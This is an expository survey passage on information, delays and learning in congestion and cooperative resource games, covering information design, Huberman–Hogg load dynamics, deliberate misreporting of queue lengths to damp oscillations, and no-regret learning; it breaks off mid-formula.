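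Acemoglu and colleagues proved that newly informed drivers are guaranteed not to end up worse off, however travel times vary with traffic, only on networks that form a chain of blocks in which every route through a block includes a road that no other route uses. Few real networks have this form, so they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. If only one group lacks full knowledge and it learns about every road, it cannot end up worse off on any series-parallel network. The network in the example is series-parallel, but both groups still don't know some of the roads, so this result doesn't apply.

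These theorems show where harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) found that ring-shaped networks are immune to the paradox, and that all networks are immune under a different measure of performance.

### When agents need to gather

On cooperative resources, it matters whether agents learn the same thing. Suppose one of two resources has quality 2 and the other quality 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Each user gets the resource's quality times the share of agents using it. Each agent in a very large population gets a private signal that correctly identifies the better resource 70% of the time.

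If everyone follows their signal, 70% of the agents get 1.4 each and 30% get 0.3 each, for an average of 1.07. An agent who did the opposite of what its signal suggested would average only 0.63, so following the signals is an equilibrium. But if all the agents ignored their signals and picked the same resource, they would average 1.5. That is also an equilibrium, because an agent who switched resources alone would get nothing. If everyone knew which resource was better, they could all choose it and get 2 each.

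Private signals would have to be right about 86% of the time for agents to do better by following them than by choosing without a signal. A public signal that is right 70% of the time gives an average payoff of 1.7 if everyone follows it, because the agents all choose the same resource even when the signal is wrong. On crowded roads, however, if everyone follows a report to the same route, the added congestion can cancel the report's benefit.

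Even when agents want to act alike, public news can do harm. In the model of Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, each agent chooses a number that should be close both to an unknown value θ and to the other agents' numbers. The weight on matching the others is *r*, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal *y*, and each agent also has a private signal *x*. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and is *α* for the public signal and *β* for the private ones. In equilibrium, each agent chooses

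[*αy* + (1 − *r*)*βx*] / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*].

An agent who cared only about θ would weight each signal by its precision. But the public signal also helps to predict what the others will do, so agents give it extra weight, and all of them repeat its error. In this model, matching others is a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss. Society therefore benefits only when the agents' numbers are close to θ. The average squared distance from θ is

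[*α* + (1 − *r*)²*β*] / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*]².

If *r* is 0.75 and private signals have a precision of 1, this average is 1 without a public signal. It rises to 1.33 when the public signal has a precision of 1/8, returns to 1 at a precision of 1/2, and falls to 0.68 at a precision of 1. Making the public signal more precise does harm only when its precision, *α*, is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)*β*, where *β* is the precision of private signals.

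Svensson replied in *The Social Value of Public Information* that this result actually favours openness. The factor (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is never more than 1/8, so a small improvement in public news can do harm only if the news is less than an eighth as precise as what each agent already knows. When both kinds of signal are equally precise, agents always do better with public news than without it. The objection is strong when officials know at least about as much as private agents, but weaker when they publish a rough early estimate to well-informed specialists.

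People may also put less weight on public news than the model predicts. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* found that, in the same model, public information always helps if agents reason only a few steps about what others think, as people tend to do in experiments.

The harm also requires that agents value acting alike more than society does. *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005, the working paper behind their 2007 article) therefore compares how agents use information in equilibrium with how they would use it to maximise their total welfare. If matching others in Morris and Shin's model were a real benefit instead of a contest, agents would still choose the same numbers, but more precise public news would always reduce their total loss. Cooperative resources are closer to this case,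 because agents who gather at them create value for one another.

Morris and Shin found that when agents want to differ from one another, they instead give too much weight to their private signals, compared with a benchmark in which all agents share the same information.

### Sharing a cost with someone who may not come

Lack of information can also keep agents cooperating. In the earlier cost-sharing example, six agents shared a resource costing 1.01. Agent 6 left for a private option costing 1/6, the others followed, and together they paid 2.45.

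*Bayesian Ignorance* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) adds a seventh agent that needs the shared resource half the time and nothing otherwise. If the other six don't know whether it will come, agent 6 will pay either 1.01/7 or 1.01/6 for sharing, with equal probability. The average is about 0.156, less than the 1/6 it would pay alone, so it stays. The others stay too, and the total cost is 1.01. If the six do know, they share when the seventh agent comes and split up when it doesn't, and the total cost averages 1.73.

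The gap grows roughly logarithmically with the number of agents. In this family of games, even the worst equilibrium among ignorant agents has a lower cost than the best equilibrium among informed ones.

Ignorance does much more damage in another of their examples, where each agent knows only its own destination. Many links lead to each destination, but only one leads to all of them. If the agents knew all the destinations, they would share that link at a total cost of 1. Because they don't, they rarely pick it, and their total cost grows in proportion to the number of agents.

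Alon and colleagues call the effect of this missing knowledge *Bayesian ignorance*. They measure it by dividing the total cost when agents know only their own needs by the average total cost when they know everyone's. For agents who all want to minimise the total, the ratio is never below 1, because they could always ignore the extra information, but for selfish agents it can be above or below 1. A later paper, *Bayesian Generalized Network Design* (Emek, Kutten and colleagues, 2019), looks for fast algorithms that let agents coordinate when they are unsure what the others will do.

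### Choosing what to reveal

In *information design*, a sender such as a navigation service chooses a rule for what it will tell each agent once it sees the state. The agents know the rule, update their beliefs when they receive a message, and do what is best for themselves. The sender can influence them only through information, not through tolls or orders.

*Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with two agents who each pick one of three roads. One of the first two roads is blocked and the other is clear, and each is equally likely to be the blocked one. The clear road costs nothing if one agent uses it and 1 each if both do. The blocked road costs each user 2, and the third road always costs slightly less than 1.2.

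| What the agents learn | Where they go | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One on each uncertain road | 2 |
| Everything | Both on the clear road | 2 |
| A public report that is right 80% of the time | One on the road reported clear, one on the third road | About 1.6 |
| One learns everything, the other nothing | The informed agent on the clear road, the other on the third road | About 1.2 |

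The public report works because it is not too accurate. If both agents took the road reported clear, each would expect a delay of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, slightly more than on the third road, so one of them takes the third road instead. With a more accurate report, both agents would go back to choosing the same road.

Telling only one agent gives the lowest possible total cost. The uninformed agent stays on the third road because an uncertain road would cost it 1.5 on average. The informed agent has a cost of zero and the other has a cost of almost 1.2, but the sender can make this fairer by choosing at random whom to inform.

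Zhou and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best public and private signals efficiently if the number of resources is fixed, but that the problem becomes much harder when there are many. On general road networks where travel time is linear in traffic, no efficient method can guarantee a total travel time below 4/3 of what the best public signal achieves, unless P = NP. Telling everyone everything already guarantees 4/3.

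*Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2019) studies agents who start in one place and decide whether to move to another, where there may be a resource. For instance, taxi drivers may hear that a concert is ending and decide whether to drive there. If the resource is there, each agent who moves receives less as more agents move. Moving has a cost whether or not the resource is there.

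Suppose there are 20 drivers, and passengers are waiting at the stadium half the time. When passengers are waiting, each of the *n* drivers who go there earns 1/√*n*. The trip costs 0.24.

- **Nobody knows whether there are passengers.** Four drivers go every time, and the 20 drivers together gain 0.04 on average.
- **Everybody knows.** When there are passengers, 17 drivers go, and competition leaves them with almost nothing. The average total gain is 0.02.
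- **The service sends four drivers when there are passengers and none otherwise.** The average total gain is 0.52.

The drivers would follow these recommendations. Those who are sent earn 0.5 each, which more than covers the trip. If the service picks the four at random, a driver told to stay thinks there is a 44% chance of passengers. A driver who went anyway would be the fifth there and would expect to earn about 0.20, less than the cost of the trip.

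A rule that specifies every possible set of drivers soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 drivers can form more than a million sets. Yang and colleagues showed that the rule only needs to set, for each driver and each group size, the probability that the driver is sent as part of a group of that size. A sampling procedure then picks which drivers to send. In their computations with 20 agents, private recommendations came close to the best possible total in most cases. Public signals did less well but usually beat telling the agents everything or nothing.

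Private recommendations also help in the example with the safe and the risky road, where no public announcement can lower the average cost below 1. The service cannot simply recommend the planner's split, because drivers told to take the safe road would ignore the advice. They would think there was a one-in-three chance that the day was good and the risky road half empty, so they would expect a cost of only 0.83 there.

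The service can instead send 65% of the drivers to the risky road on good days and 15% on bad days. The drivers sent there on bad days make the road less attractive to the others, and no driver gains by ignoring the recommendation. The average cost is about 0.90, close to the planner's 0.875, and no other rule that drivers would follow does noticeably better.

*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such recommendations to reach the planner's optimum exactly in a class of networks with linear travel times. The paper considers only fair rules, under which all drivers making the same trip have the same chance of receiving each message. It also proves that the service needs no messages other than route recommendations that drivers want to follow.

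These schemes depend on strong assumptions. Drivers must not compare their private messages, or they could work out more than the service meant to reveal. They must also believe that the service follows its announced rule, and agree on how likely each state was to begin with. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) drops the last assumption and studies signals for drivers who hold different beliefs.

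On cooperative resources, a sender should usually keep agents together. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, when agents benefit from one another's moves, the best private rule makes their recommendations agree as much as possible. In the example with qualities of 2 and 1, the sender can announce the better resource to everyone. But if all the agents expect one another to go to the worse resource, they will gather there despite the announcement and get 1 each. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) addresses this problem in very large populations. Full implementation means that every equilibrium gives the outcome the sender wants.

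## What does a population do when its information is noisy and late?

A traffic service can report only what it has already measured, and the roads may have changed by the time drivers act on the report. Agents who share resources also tend to choose repeatedly. In 1988 Huberman and Hogg proposed a model of how the loads on shared resources change over time as agents keep reconsidering their choices, using information that is somewhat wrong and somewhat old.

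### The model

A very large population chooses between two resources. A share *f* of the agents use resource 1, which pays each of them *G*₁, and the rest use resource 2, which pays *G*₂. Youssefmir and Huberman describe the agents by three numbers:

- α is the rate at which each agent reviews its choice. Reviews happen at random moments, and the average time between one agent's reviews is 1/α, the *review interval*.
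- σ is the noise, the standard deviation of the bell curve that an agent's perceived payoffs follow.
- τ is the information delay. At time *t*, agents react to the loads at time *t* − τ.

At each review, an agent picks the resource with the higher perceived payoff. Each of the two estimates has its own error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability that the agent picks resource 1 is therefore

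ρ = ½[1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂)/2σ)].

Here erf is the error function, which is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive values and −1 for large negative ones. With σ = 0.25, an agent picks resource 1 half the time if both resources have the same payoff, and 92% of the time if resource 1's payoff is 0.5 higher.

The share on resource 1 then changes according to

d*f*/d*t* = −α[*f*(*t*) − ρ(*f*(*t* − τ))].

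Of the agents who review at any moment, a share *f* used resource 1 before and a share ρ use it afterwards. If *f* is 60% and ρ is 90%, the share on resource 1 starts to rise at a rate of 30 percentage points per review interval. The population is at a *rest point* when *f* equals ρ, because as many agents then join each resource as leave it. The equation ignores random fluctuations, which normally matter less as the population grows.

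### Late figures on competitive resources

Suppose both resources are competitive and each yields a constant minus *a* times its own share of the agents. An even split is then a rest point, however noisy the estimates are. It is the only rest point because ρ falls as *f* rises, which means the two can be equal at only one value of *f*. Noise alone does no harm here, since agents who choose at random also split evenly.

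Delay does more damage than noise. Suppose there is no noise and the figures are one review interval old. When the share of agents on resource 1 rises past one half, the figures still show it below one half, so everyone who reviews during the next interval chooses resource 1. The share reaches 82% before the figures show that the resource is too crowded. It then falls to 18% for the same reason, and a full cycle takes about three review intervals. During two-thirds of each cycle, agents who follow the figures choose the resource that is now more crowded. The average agent loses 0.58*a* to crowding, compared with 0.5*a* if everyone ignored the figures and tossed a coin.

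The six agents who all moved at once also went back and forth. Here the reviews happen at different times, and the delay alone causes the swings. When the figures are only a tenth of a review interval old, the share moves between about 45% and 55%.

Noise can stop these swings because agents then react less sharply to small differences in load. Let *b* be the strength of their reaction near the even split: if the figures show one percentage point too many on resource 1, *b* points fewer of the reviewing agents choose it. In this example, *b* = *a*/(σ√π), so more noise means a weaker reaction. A small excess *x* on resource 1 follows

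d*x*/d*t* = −α[*x*(*t*) + *b·x*(*t* − τ)].

The first term in the brackets always shrinks the excess. The second is a late correction, which may arrive when the excess has already become a shortage and make the shortage worse. If *b* is less than 1, which means that σ is above *a*/√π or about 0.56*a*, the late correction is too weak to keep the swings going, however long the delay. If *b* is more than 1, the even split becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

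τ = arccos(−1/*b*)/(α√(*b*² − 1)).

For *a* = 1 and σ = 0.25, *b* is 2.26 and the limit is almost exactly one review interval.

### The same noise on cooperative resources

If each resource's payoff is instead a constant plus *a* times its share of the agents, agents join the resource that looks more crowded. When noise is above 0.56*a*, the same threshold as before, they make too many mistakes to gather, and the even split is the only rest point. At lower noise the even split is unstable, and there are two stable rest points, each with most of the agents on one resource.

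| Noise σ, for *a* = 1 | Competitive: longest delay at which the even split is stable, in review intervals | Cooperative: share on the more popular resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 81% |
| 0.6 | no limit | 50% |

Noise therefore keeps the competitive population from oscillating but scatters the cooperative one across resources. Suppose each cooperative resource gives each of its users a payoff equal to the fraction of agents using it. At σ = 0.5, the average payoff is about 0.69, compared with 1 if all agents chose the same resource.

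Huberman and Glance, in *Beliefs and Cooperation*, use the same equation for people who decide whether to contribute to a common good. They found that delay does not affect the stability of a rest point if crowding helps, meaning that people are more willing to contribute when more others do. Out-of-date information still encourages agents to follow the crowd, so it can slow their approach to a rest point but cannot make them oscillate around it.

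When the delay is very long and σ = 0.25, the competitive population keeps swinging between having 99.8% of its agents on resource 1 and 99.8% on resource 2. The cooperative population settles at one of these same two splits.

### A resource that is cooperative and then competitive

Huberman and his colleagues mostly studied the mixed case introduced earlier, in which resource 1 has a payoff of 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² and resource 2 has a payoff of 7 minus three times the share of agents using it. The two payoffs are equal when three-quarters of the agents use resource 1. This split also gives the highest average payoff, 6.25, so agents with perfect information would do as well as a planner could.

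With noise of σ = 0.25, the rest point moves from 75% to about 70%, because mistaken agents are more likely to leave the popular resource than to join it. The average payoff barely falls and is still about 6.23. As the noise grows, the rest point moves closer to an even split.

Delay is again the greater danger. At the rest point the reaction strength is 3.41, so the population becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about 0.57 review intervals. If agents review their choices once an hour on average, information more than about 34 minutes old is enough to start an oscillation.

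With longer delays, the oscillation can turn into chaos, in which the load never settles into a repeating pattern and tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. Huberman and Hogg show this progression in their chapter of *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993). The shape of the payoffs helps to explain it. When the delay is much longer than a review interval, the share on resource 1 is close to the value of ρ for the share one delay earlier:

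1. If agents see half the population on resource 1, they find that it pays 0.67 more than resource 2, and 97% of them choose it.
2. If they see 97% there, they find it badly overcrowded, and nearly all of them leave.
3. If they see it empty, both resources appear to pay 4, so the agents choose at random and half of them return.

Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that when a rule of this kind has a cycle of three steps, it also has paths that never settle into any cycle. With the two purely competitive resources, agents who see resource 1 empty all return to it, so the population just alternates between two splits.

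Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman tested the equation against simulations of individual agents in 1989, and *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* reports that the two matched. According to Huberman and Hogg's chapter, experiments also revealed that agents with overly clever ways of making decisions can themselves cause chaos.

Extrapolating from old figures can make a population less stable. Suppose each agent knows how old its figures are and corrects them by assuming that the last visible trend has continued. In the mixed case, this correction reduces the longest delay at which the population is stable from 0.57 to about 0.28 review intervals. The correction works well for slow changes, but during a fast oscillation the trend has already reversed, so all the agents overshoot together.

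### Rewarding agents who do well

Agents with stale figures can sometimes do better by using even older ones. In the noise-free competitive example, a cycle takes about three review intervals and the figures are one interval old. An agent that looks back two more intervals sees the load from one cycle ago, which is the same as the load now, so it can always pick the less crowded resource. But if many agents do this, they change the cycle and the method stops working.

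Hogg and Huberman used this idea to stabilise the population in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Each agent's strategy is the extra time it looks back. From time to time, agents switch strategies, picking each one with a probability equal to its users' share of the population's total payoff. If 10% of the agents use a strategy but earn 12% of the total, it gains users. This switching could happen through agents imitating successful neighbours, or through successful programs earning money and outbidding others for computer time. No agent needs to know which strategy is best or how the whole system works.

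Huberman and Hogg's chapter shows this in the mixed case with a basic delay of 10 time units and extra delays of up to 40. Without rewards, the load is chaotic. With them, its oscillations shrink until it settles at the rest point it would have without delay. It also returns there after a disturbance. While the load is still oscillating, agents with extra delays of about 12, 26 and 34 become much more common. With the basic delay included, their total delays match cycles of 22, 36 and 44 time units.

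The population becomes stable because its agents stop reacting to the same moment. Some respond to a recent excess and others to an earlier shortage, so their mistakes partly cancel. Huberman and Hogg derived a condition for how much diversity this takes. With the payoffs and noise of the mixed case, it implies that a population is stable at any basic delay if its extra delays are exponentially distributed (short ones are the most common) and average at least twice the basic delay. If the extra delays are instead spread evenly between zero and some maximum, that maximum must be more than six times the basic delay to stabilise a population that would otherwise oscillate. The extra delays in the demonstration went up to only four times the basic delay, but the rewards changed how common each one was. With a smaller range, the load kept oscillating.

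A fixed mix of strategies could also keep the population stable if nothing ever changed. Huberman and Hogg preferred rewards because machines crash and new tasks arrive, which can make a stable mix unstable. But stronger rewards are not always better. The population settled sooner when they made rewards proportional to the square of performance, but it never settled when they gave all the reward to roughly the top tenth of performers, because too many agents adopted the same successful strategy and it stopped being successful.

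Huberman and Hogg also assumed in their demonstration that rewards depend on what agents currently earn. They left open whether rewards for past performance would work as well, and whether the method extends to kinds of diversity other than extra delays.

In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao studied minority games, in which each agent wants to be on the less popular side. They found that agents coordinate better if they start with different preferences among their strategies.

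Each agent can instead smooth its own information. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) extended the Hogg–Huberman model to more than two agents and resources. It stabilised the model with an exponential filter, which averages values over time and gives older ones less weight, and by averaging the payoffs of each resource. If every agent averages past loads with such a filter, the population reacts to small disturbances as if its agents had exponentially distributed extra delays.

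### Why instability comes back

Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same mixed payoffs. The agents could choose among 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45 review intervals, and at first 80% of them used the shortest delay. The load settled near the predicted value, but sudden bursts of large swings kept interrupting the calm. Youssefmir and Huberman called this *clustered volatility*. The equations predict instead that a population with rewards will stay at its rest point once it has settled.

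The bursts happen because rewards stop maintaining the mix of strategies when the load is steady. Figures from 5 intervals ago and from 45 intervals ago are then the same, so all the strategies earn the same payoff, and the mix drifts at random as individual agents switch. Many different mixes can keep the load steady, but if the mix drifts too far, small disturbances grow. The strategies then earn different payoffs again, and the rewards push the mix back to where the load is stable.

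Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 2,000 agents using three strategies, with delays of 0, 3 and 5 review intervals. They calculated which mixes of strategies were stable and tracked the mix before, during and after a burst. The mix moved around the stable region, crossed the boundary just as the burst began, and then returned. With these payoffs, a mix is certain to be stable if more than about 35% of the agents have no delay, whatever delays the others have. In calm periods, however, up-to-date figures give agents no advantage, so nothing keeps that share from falling.

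Bursts were more frequent but shorter when agents switched strategies at a fifth of the rate at which they reviewed resources than when they switched at a hundredth of that rate.

A larger population should make a steady load steadier, because the random fluctuations of many agents mostly cancel out, but it may not keep the load steady indefinitely. Nothing pushes the mix back as it drifts within the stable region, so even small fluctuations can eventually carry it to the boundary.

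Bursts can also occur when all agents have the same delay. In another simulation, all 5,000 agents had a delay of 10, and their 20 strategies were different degrees of preference for one resource or the other. The equations predicted that the load would settle at 75% on resource 1, where both resources gave the same payoff, because the preferences could offset the effect of noise, but the simulation again produced bursts. Bursts can occur even when the strategies' payoffs are not exactly equal. If agents sometimes pick a strategy at random, the mix moves towards equal use of all strategies, which causes more bursts if the equal mix is unstable.

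Youssefmir and Huberman speculated that the same process might explain why large movements in share prices and exchange rates come in clusters. Their evidence is a resemblance between the patterns. They acknowledged that in times of high inflation, currencies might instead be reacting strongly to outside shocks.

### Getting stuck in the worse state

Cooperative populations can instead settle quickly at the wrong rest point and stay there. In a very large population without outside disturbances, a stable rest point lasts forever. In a finite one, enough agents may eventually make the same mistake at about the same time to draw the others away from it. H. A. Ceccatto and Huberman worked out in 1989 how long this takes.

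Huberman and Glance define a function Ω whose slope at each share *f* is *f* − ρ(*f*). It has a valley at each stable rest point and a hill between the valleys. Random mistakes move the population around in its valley and occasionally take it over the hill. The average wait before it crosses grows exponentially with the number of agents and the height of the hill, and shortens as the noise increases. Once enough agents have changed, the rest follow in a time that grows only with the logarithm of their number. A population may therefore show no sign of change for a very long time and then switch almost at once. A state that lasts this long without being permanent is called *metastable*.

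To see how large the effect is, suppose the six agents in the cooperative example all start on A, where each gets 6, although each would get 9 if they all used B. They review their choices one at a time, allow for their own effect on the load, and see the payoffs with noise σ.

| Number of agents | Noise σ | Average wait until all are on B, in review intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 38 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,400 |
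| 12, with payoffs per user halved at each load | 1.5 | 400 |

Halving the payoffs keeps them at 6 and 9 when all twelve agents gather. Six agents with noise of 1.5 would take about five million review intervals to go from B back to A. Mistakes therefore help these agents, who would never leave A without them.

However, noise does not always lead agents to the better resource. In the version where A yields θ plus its load, reviews of this kind put all six agents on B more often than all on A in the long run if θ is below 1.75, and all on A more often if θ is above 1.75. Private signals give the same threshold. At θ = 2.5, the agents therefore spend more time all on A than all on B, although they would get more if they were all on B.

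Huberman and Glance give an example where this goes badly. Each member of a group can give up 1 to produce a benefit of 2.5, which the whole group shares equally. If everyone contributes, each gains 1.5. A member gets back only a small part of the benefit it produces, so it contributes only if it expects this to encourage others. It expects to have less influence in a larger group. When two groups of six in which everyone contributes merge, contributing remains stable for a while, but the lowest valley is now the one where nobody contributes. In one simulation, cooperation lasted for almost 4,000 time steps before suddenly collapsing. Raising the chance of misperceiving an action from 7% to 9% brought the collapse after hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Huberman and Glance call the lowest valley the optimal state, although here everyone is worse off in it than when everyone contributes.

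In another model, people contribute when a moderate number of others do, but not when so many do that one more seems to make little difference. Contributing is then like a resource that is cooperative at low loads and competitive at high ones. If the information is old enough, the state with many contributors becomes unstable. In one simulation with ten people and a delay of four time steps, the group alternated between long periods with almost no contributors and periods of chaotic change. More noise, or more diversity in people's beliefs, can make the state with many contributors stable again.

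### Reporting false loads

Since noise can prevent oscillation, the operator of a resource might add some on purpose. Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Efficiency through disinformation*, examined this with two servers that each take one unit of time to process a request and keep the others in a queue. Clients send each new request to the server whose queue was shorter a time τ ago.

While both servers are busy, they complete two requests per unit of time, and two clients send new ones. Clients see the queue lengths after a delay τ, so all new requests go to the queue that was shorter τ earlier, and the difference between the queues changes by 2 per unit of time. It keeps changing in the same direction for τ after the queues become equal, so it swings between 2τ and −2τ, and each cycle takes 4τ. With a delay of 5, the difference peaks at 10 requests in each direction and a cycle takes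 20 units of time, whether there are 100 clients or 1,000.

If the swings become large enough to empty a queue, its server stands idle and the system slows down. With 100 clients and a delay of 100, the servers complete an average of 1.5 requests per unit of time instead of 2.

If each report has a probability *p* of naming the wrong server, some clients go to each server at all times, and the swings are 1 − 2*p* times as large as they would be without errors. When a quarter of the reports are wrong, the swings are half as large. Clients lose little by following such reports, because even a correct report arrives late and names the server that now has the shorter queue only half the time.

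In the Huberman–Hogg model, false reports can stop the oscillation. On the two competitive resources with *a* = 1 and σ = 0.25, the even split becomes stable at any delay if at least 28% of agents see the two loads swapped. The reaction strength is then at most 1.

Metzler and colleagues identified two drawbacks of false reports. Clients' choices become more random, so the queues may grow uneven by chance. This can outweigh the benefit if the original swings involved only a few requests. Clients also become less able to respond to real changes. If 20% of clients always use server 1, the others can make up for this only if at most 37.5% of reports are false. If 30% do, the limit is about 29%.

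A server can get the same effect without lying about its queue by turning some requests away at random, so that clients try the other server. Rejecting a third of all requests is equivalent to making a quarter of the reports false. Metzler and colleagues found that rejecting more requests when the queue is longer works better, because this also corrects chance differences between the queues. But if the servers reject too readily, many clients can be turned away by both.

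Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam tested this kind of rejection with 20 simulated consumers and two resources in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* (2008). In one version, the resources are like supermarket checkouts, where consumers wait in line. In the other, they are like cinemas, where the first person to arrive gets a seat worth 15, the next a seat worth 14, and so on. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

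| Information delay | Checkout time without / with rejection | Cinema seat value without / with rejection | Cinema visits without / with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 / 160 | 9.6 / 9.7 | 331 / 303 |
| 50 | 160 / 160 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 332 / 303 |
| 100 | 167 / 161 | 7.6 / 9.6 | 331 / 300 |

With a delay of 100, rejection almost eliminated the extra time at the checkouts and restored the value of the cinema seats. But about a third of checkout requests and two-thirds of cinema requests were rejected, and consumers lost time trying again. With a delay of 50, rejection gave cinema visitors better seats on average but reduced the number of visits. Multiplying average seat value by the number of visits gives a total of about 2,970 with rejection and 3,020 without it. With a delay of 100, the totals are 2,880 with rejection and 2,520 without it, so rejection is clearly worthwhile only when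 the oscillation is severe.

Klein and colleagues therefore had each resource check its own recent load for regular swings and reject requests only when it found them. This kept most of the benefit at a delay of 100, with a checkout time of 161 and an average seat value of 9.3. Without a delay, the checkouts rejected no requests and the cinemas rejected only 6%. A resource could still mistake an ordinary rise and fall in demand for these swings, so each one also compared its load with the other's. Changes in total demand move both loads in the same direction, whereas stale information makes one rise as the other falls.

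The main advantage over Hogg and Huberman's remedy is that operators need no control over the agents. Klein and colleagues argue that in an open network, nobody can make sure other people's programs use a suitable mix of strategies. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) had already found that false reports about queues improve performance under a wide range of conditions. However, the 2008 simulations covered only two resources, and consumers always tried the other one after a rejection. If consumers instead sent every request to both resources at once, they could add to the load that the rejections were meant to control.

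## Can agents learn the payoffs by playing, and does learning settle?

Drivers new to a city do not know how long each road takes or how much traffic slows it down, but they can find out by driving. They interfere with one another's learning, because the travel time each driver observes depends on how many others used the road that day, and those others are also changing routes as they learn.

### Exploring by agreement

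Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games*, studied agents who each pick one resource per round. The agents know how many of them there are, an upper limit on costs, and that a resource's cost never falls as more agents use it. They assign no probabilities to anything else. After each round, every agent sees what the others chose, but only its own cost.

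A *learning equilibrium* is a set of learning algorithms, one for each agent, that meets the following condition. For any small amount ε, there is a number of rounds after which no agent could have lowered its average cost by more than ε with a different algorithm. This must hold whatever the true costs are, whereas a Bayesian Nash equilibrium only requires that switching strategies does not lower an agent's cost on average over the possible situations.

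Ashlagi and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists by constructing one, which also brings the total cost down to the minimum:

1. The agents follow a fixed timetable in which each of them visits every resource with every possible number of companions. They all learn all the costs this way.
2. They work out which assignment has the lowest total cost and rotate through it. In each round, every agent takes over its neighbour's place, so all of them have the same average cost in the long run.
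3. If an agent departs from the timetable or the rotation, the others see it. They then settle into an equilibrium among themselves, as if the departing agent did not exist, and it has to make do with the best place left.

Suppose four agents choose among a narrow road, where each agent's delay equals the number of agents on it, and two wide roads, where the delay is always 4. The total delay is lowest, at 12, when two agents use the narrow road. In the rotation, each agent therefore has a delay of 2 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 3. An agent whose turn it is to take a wide road could reduce its delay by 1 by joining the narrow road. But the other three would then use the narrow road in every later round, and the agent that deviated would have a delay of 4 whichever road it took.

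That agent might also try to stop the others from learning the costs they need. To measure a resource's cost at a load of 3, the others send two agents there, and a third tosses a coin to decide whether to join. The load is then 3 with probability one half whatever the departing agent does, so a few attempts are usually enough.

Tennenholtz and Aviv Zohar extended the result in 2009 to congestion games in which agents may need several resources at once and all have the same options. They also found games in which agents have different options and no learning equilibrium exists. The construction suits programs that share a design but not commuters, because the agents must agree on a long timetable in advance and watch one another's choices.

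### Learning without regret

Agents can also learn separately. Computer scientists judge a learning rule by its *regret*, which is how much higher the agent's total payoff would have been if it had made the best single choice in every round. A rule is *no-regret* if the regret per round shrinks towards zero however the other agents behave.

The best-known rule of this kind is *multiplicative weights*. An agent chooses among resources according to a set of probabilities. After each round, it multiplies each resource's probability by (1 − ε)^cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This shifts probability from higher-cost resources to lower-cost ones, and a larger step size ε makes the shift stronger. The rule is no-regret if ε shrinks over time at a suitable rate.

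Suppose a very large number of drivers choose between two identical roads. Each road's travel time is proportional to its share of the drivers and reaches 30 minutes when everyone uses it. With a step size of 0.1, each extra minute of travel lowers a road's weight by 10%. If 60% of the drivers start on road 1, it takes 18 minutes and road 2 takes 12. The six extra minutes multiply the odds of picking road 1 by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and its share falls to 44%. In the next two rounds its share is 53% and then 48%, and the drivers soon split evenly.

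Agents can be free of regret without being in equilibrium. Suppose two agents share two identical resources, A and B, each with a cost equal to its load, and repeat four rounds: both on A, both on B, one on each, then one on each with the agents swapped. They collide in half the rounds. Yet each agent's average cost is 1.5, the same as if it had stayed on either resource throughout, so neither has any regret. Such patterns are called *coarse correlated equilibria*. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, point out that these equilibria can even include choices that are always worse than another.

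Multiplicative weights has a stronger guarantee. In *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved that, with small enough step sizes, it leads to a pure equilibrium in almost all congestion games with finitely many agents. The exceptions have probability zero when each resource's costs are drawn independently at random. To see why learning can move away from a mixed equilibrium, suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose between A and B. They are in equilibrium but often collide. If one starts to favor A, the other does better by favoring B, so learning drives them apart. Agents who learn this way can therefore avoid some of the worst equilibria that the price of anarchy includes.

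### When everyone overreacts

Now suppose each of the two roads takes 60 minutes when everyone uses it, and nothing else changes. Road 1's share starts at 60%, goes to 30%, then 85%, then 6%, and then alternates between about 6% and 94%. The average trip takes about 54 minutes, compared with 30 if the drivers split evenly. As with delayed information, the drivers all correct the same imbalance at once and overshoot.

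Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, worked out when this happens. If *x* is the share on road 1 and *b* is its share in equilibrium, the share in the next round is

*x* / [*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))].

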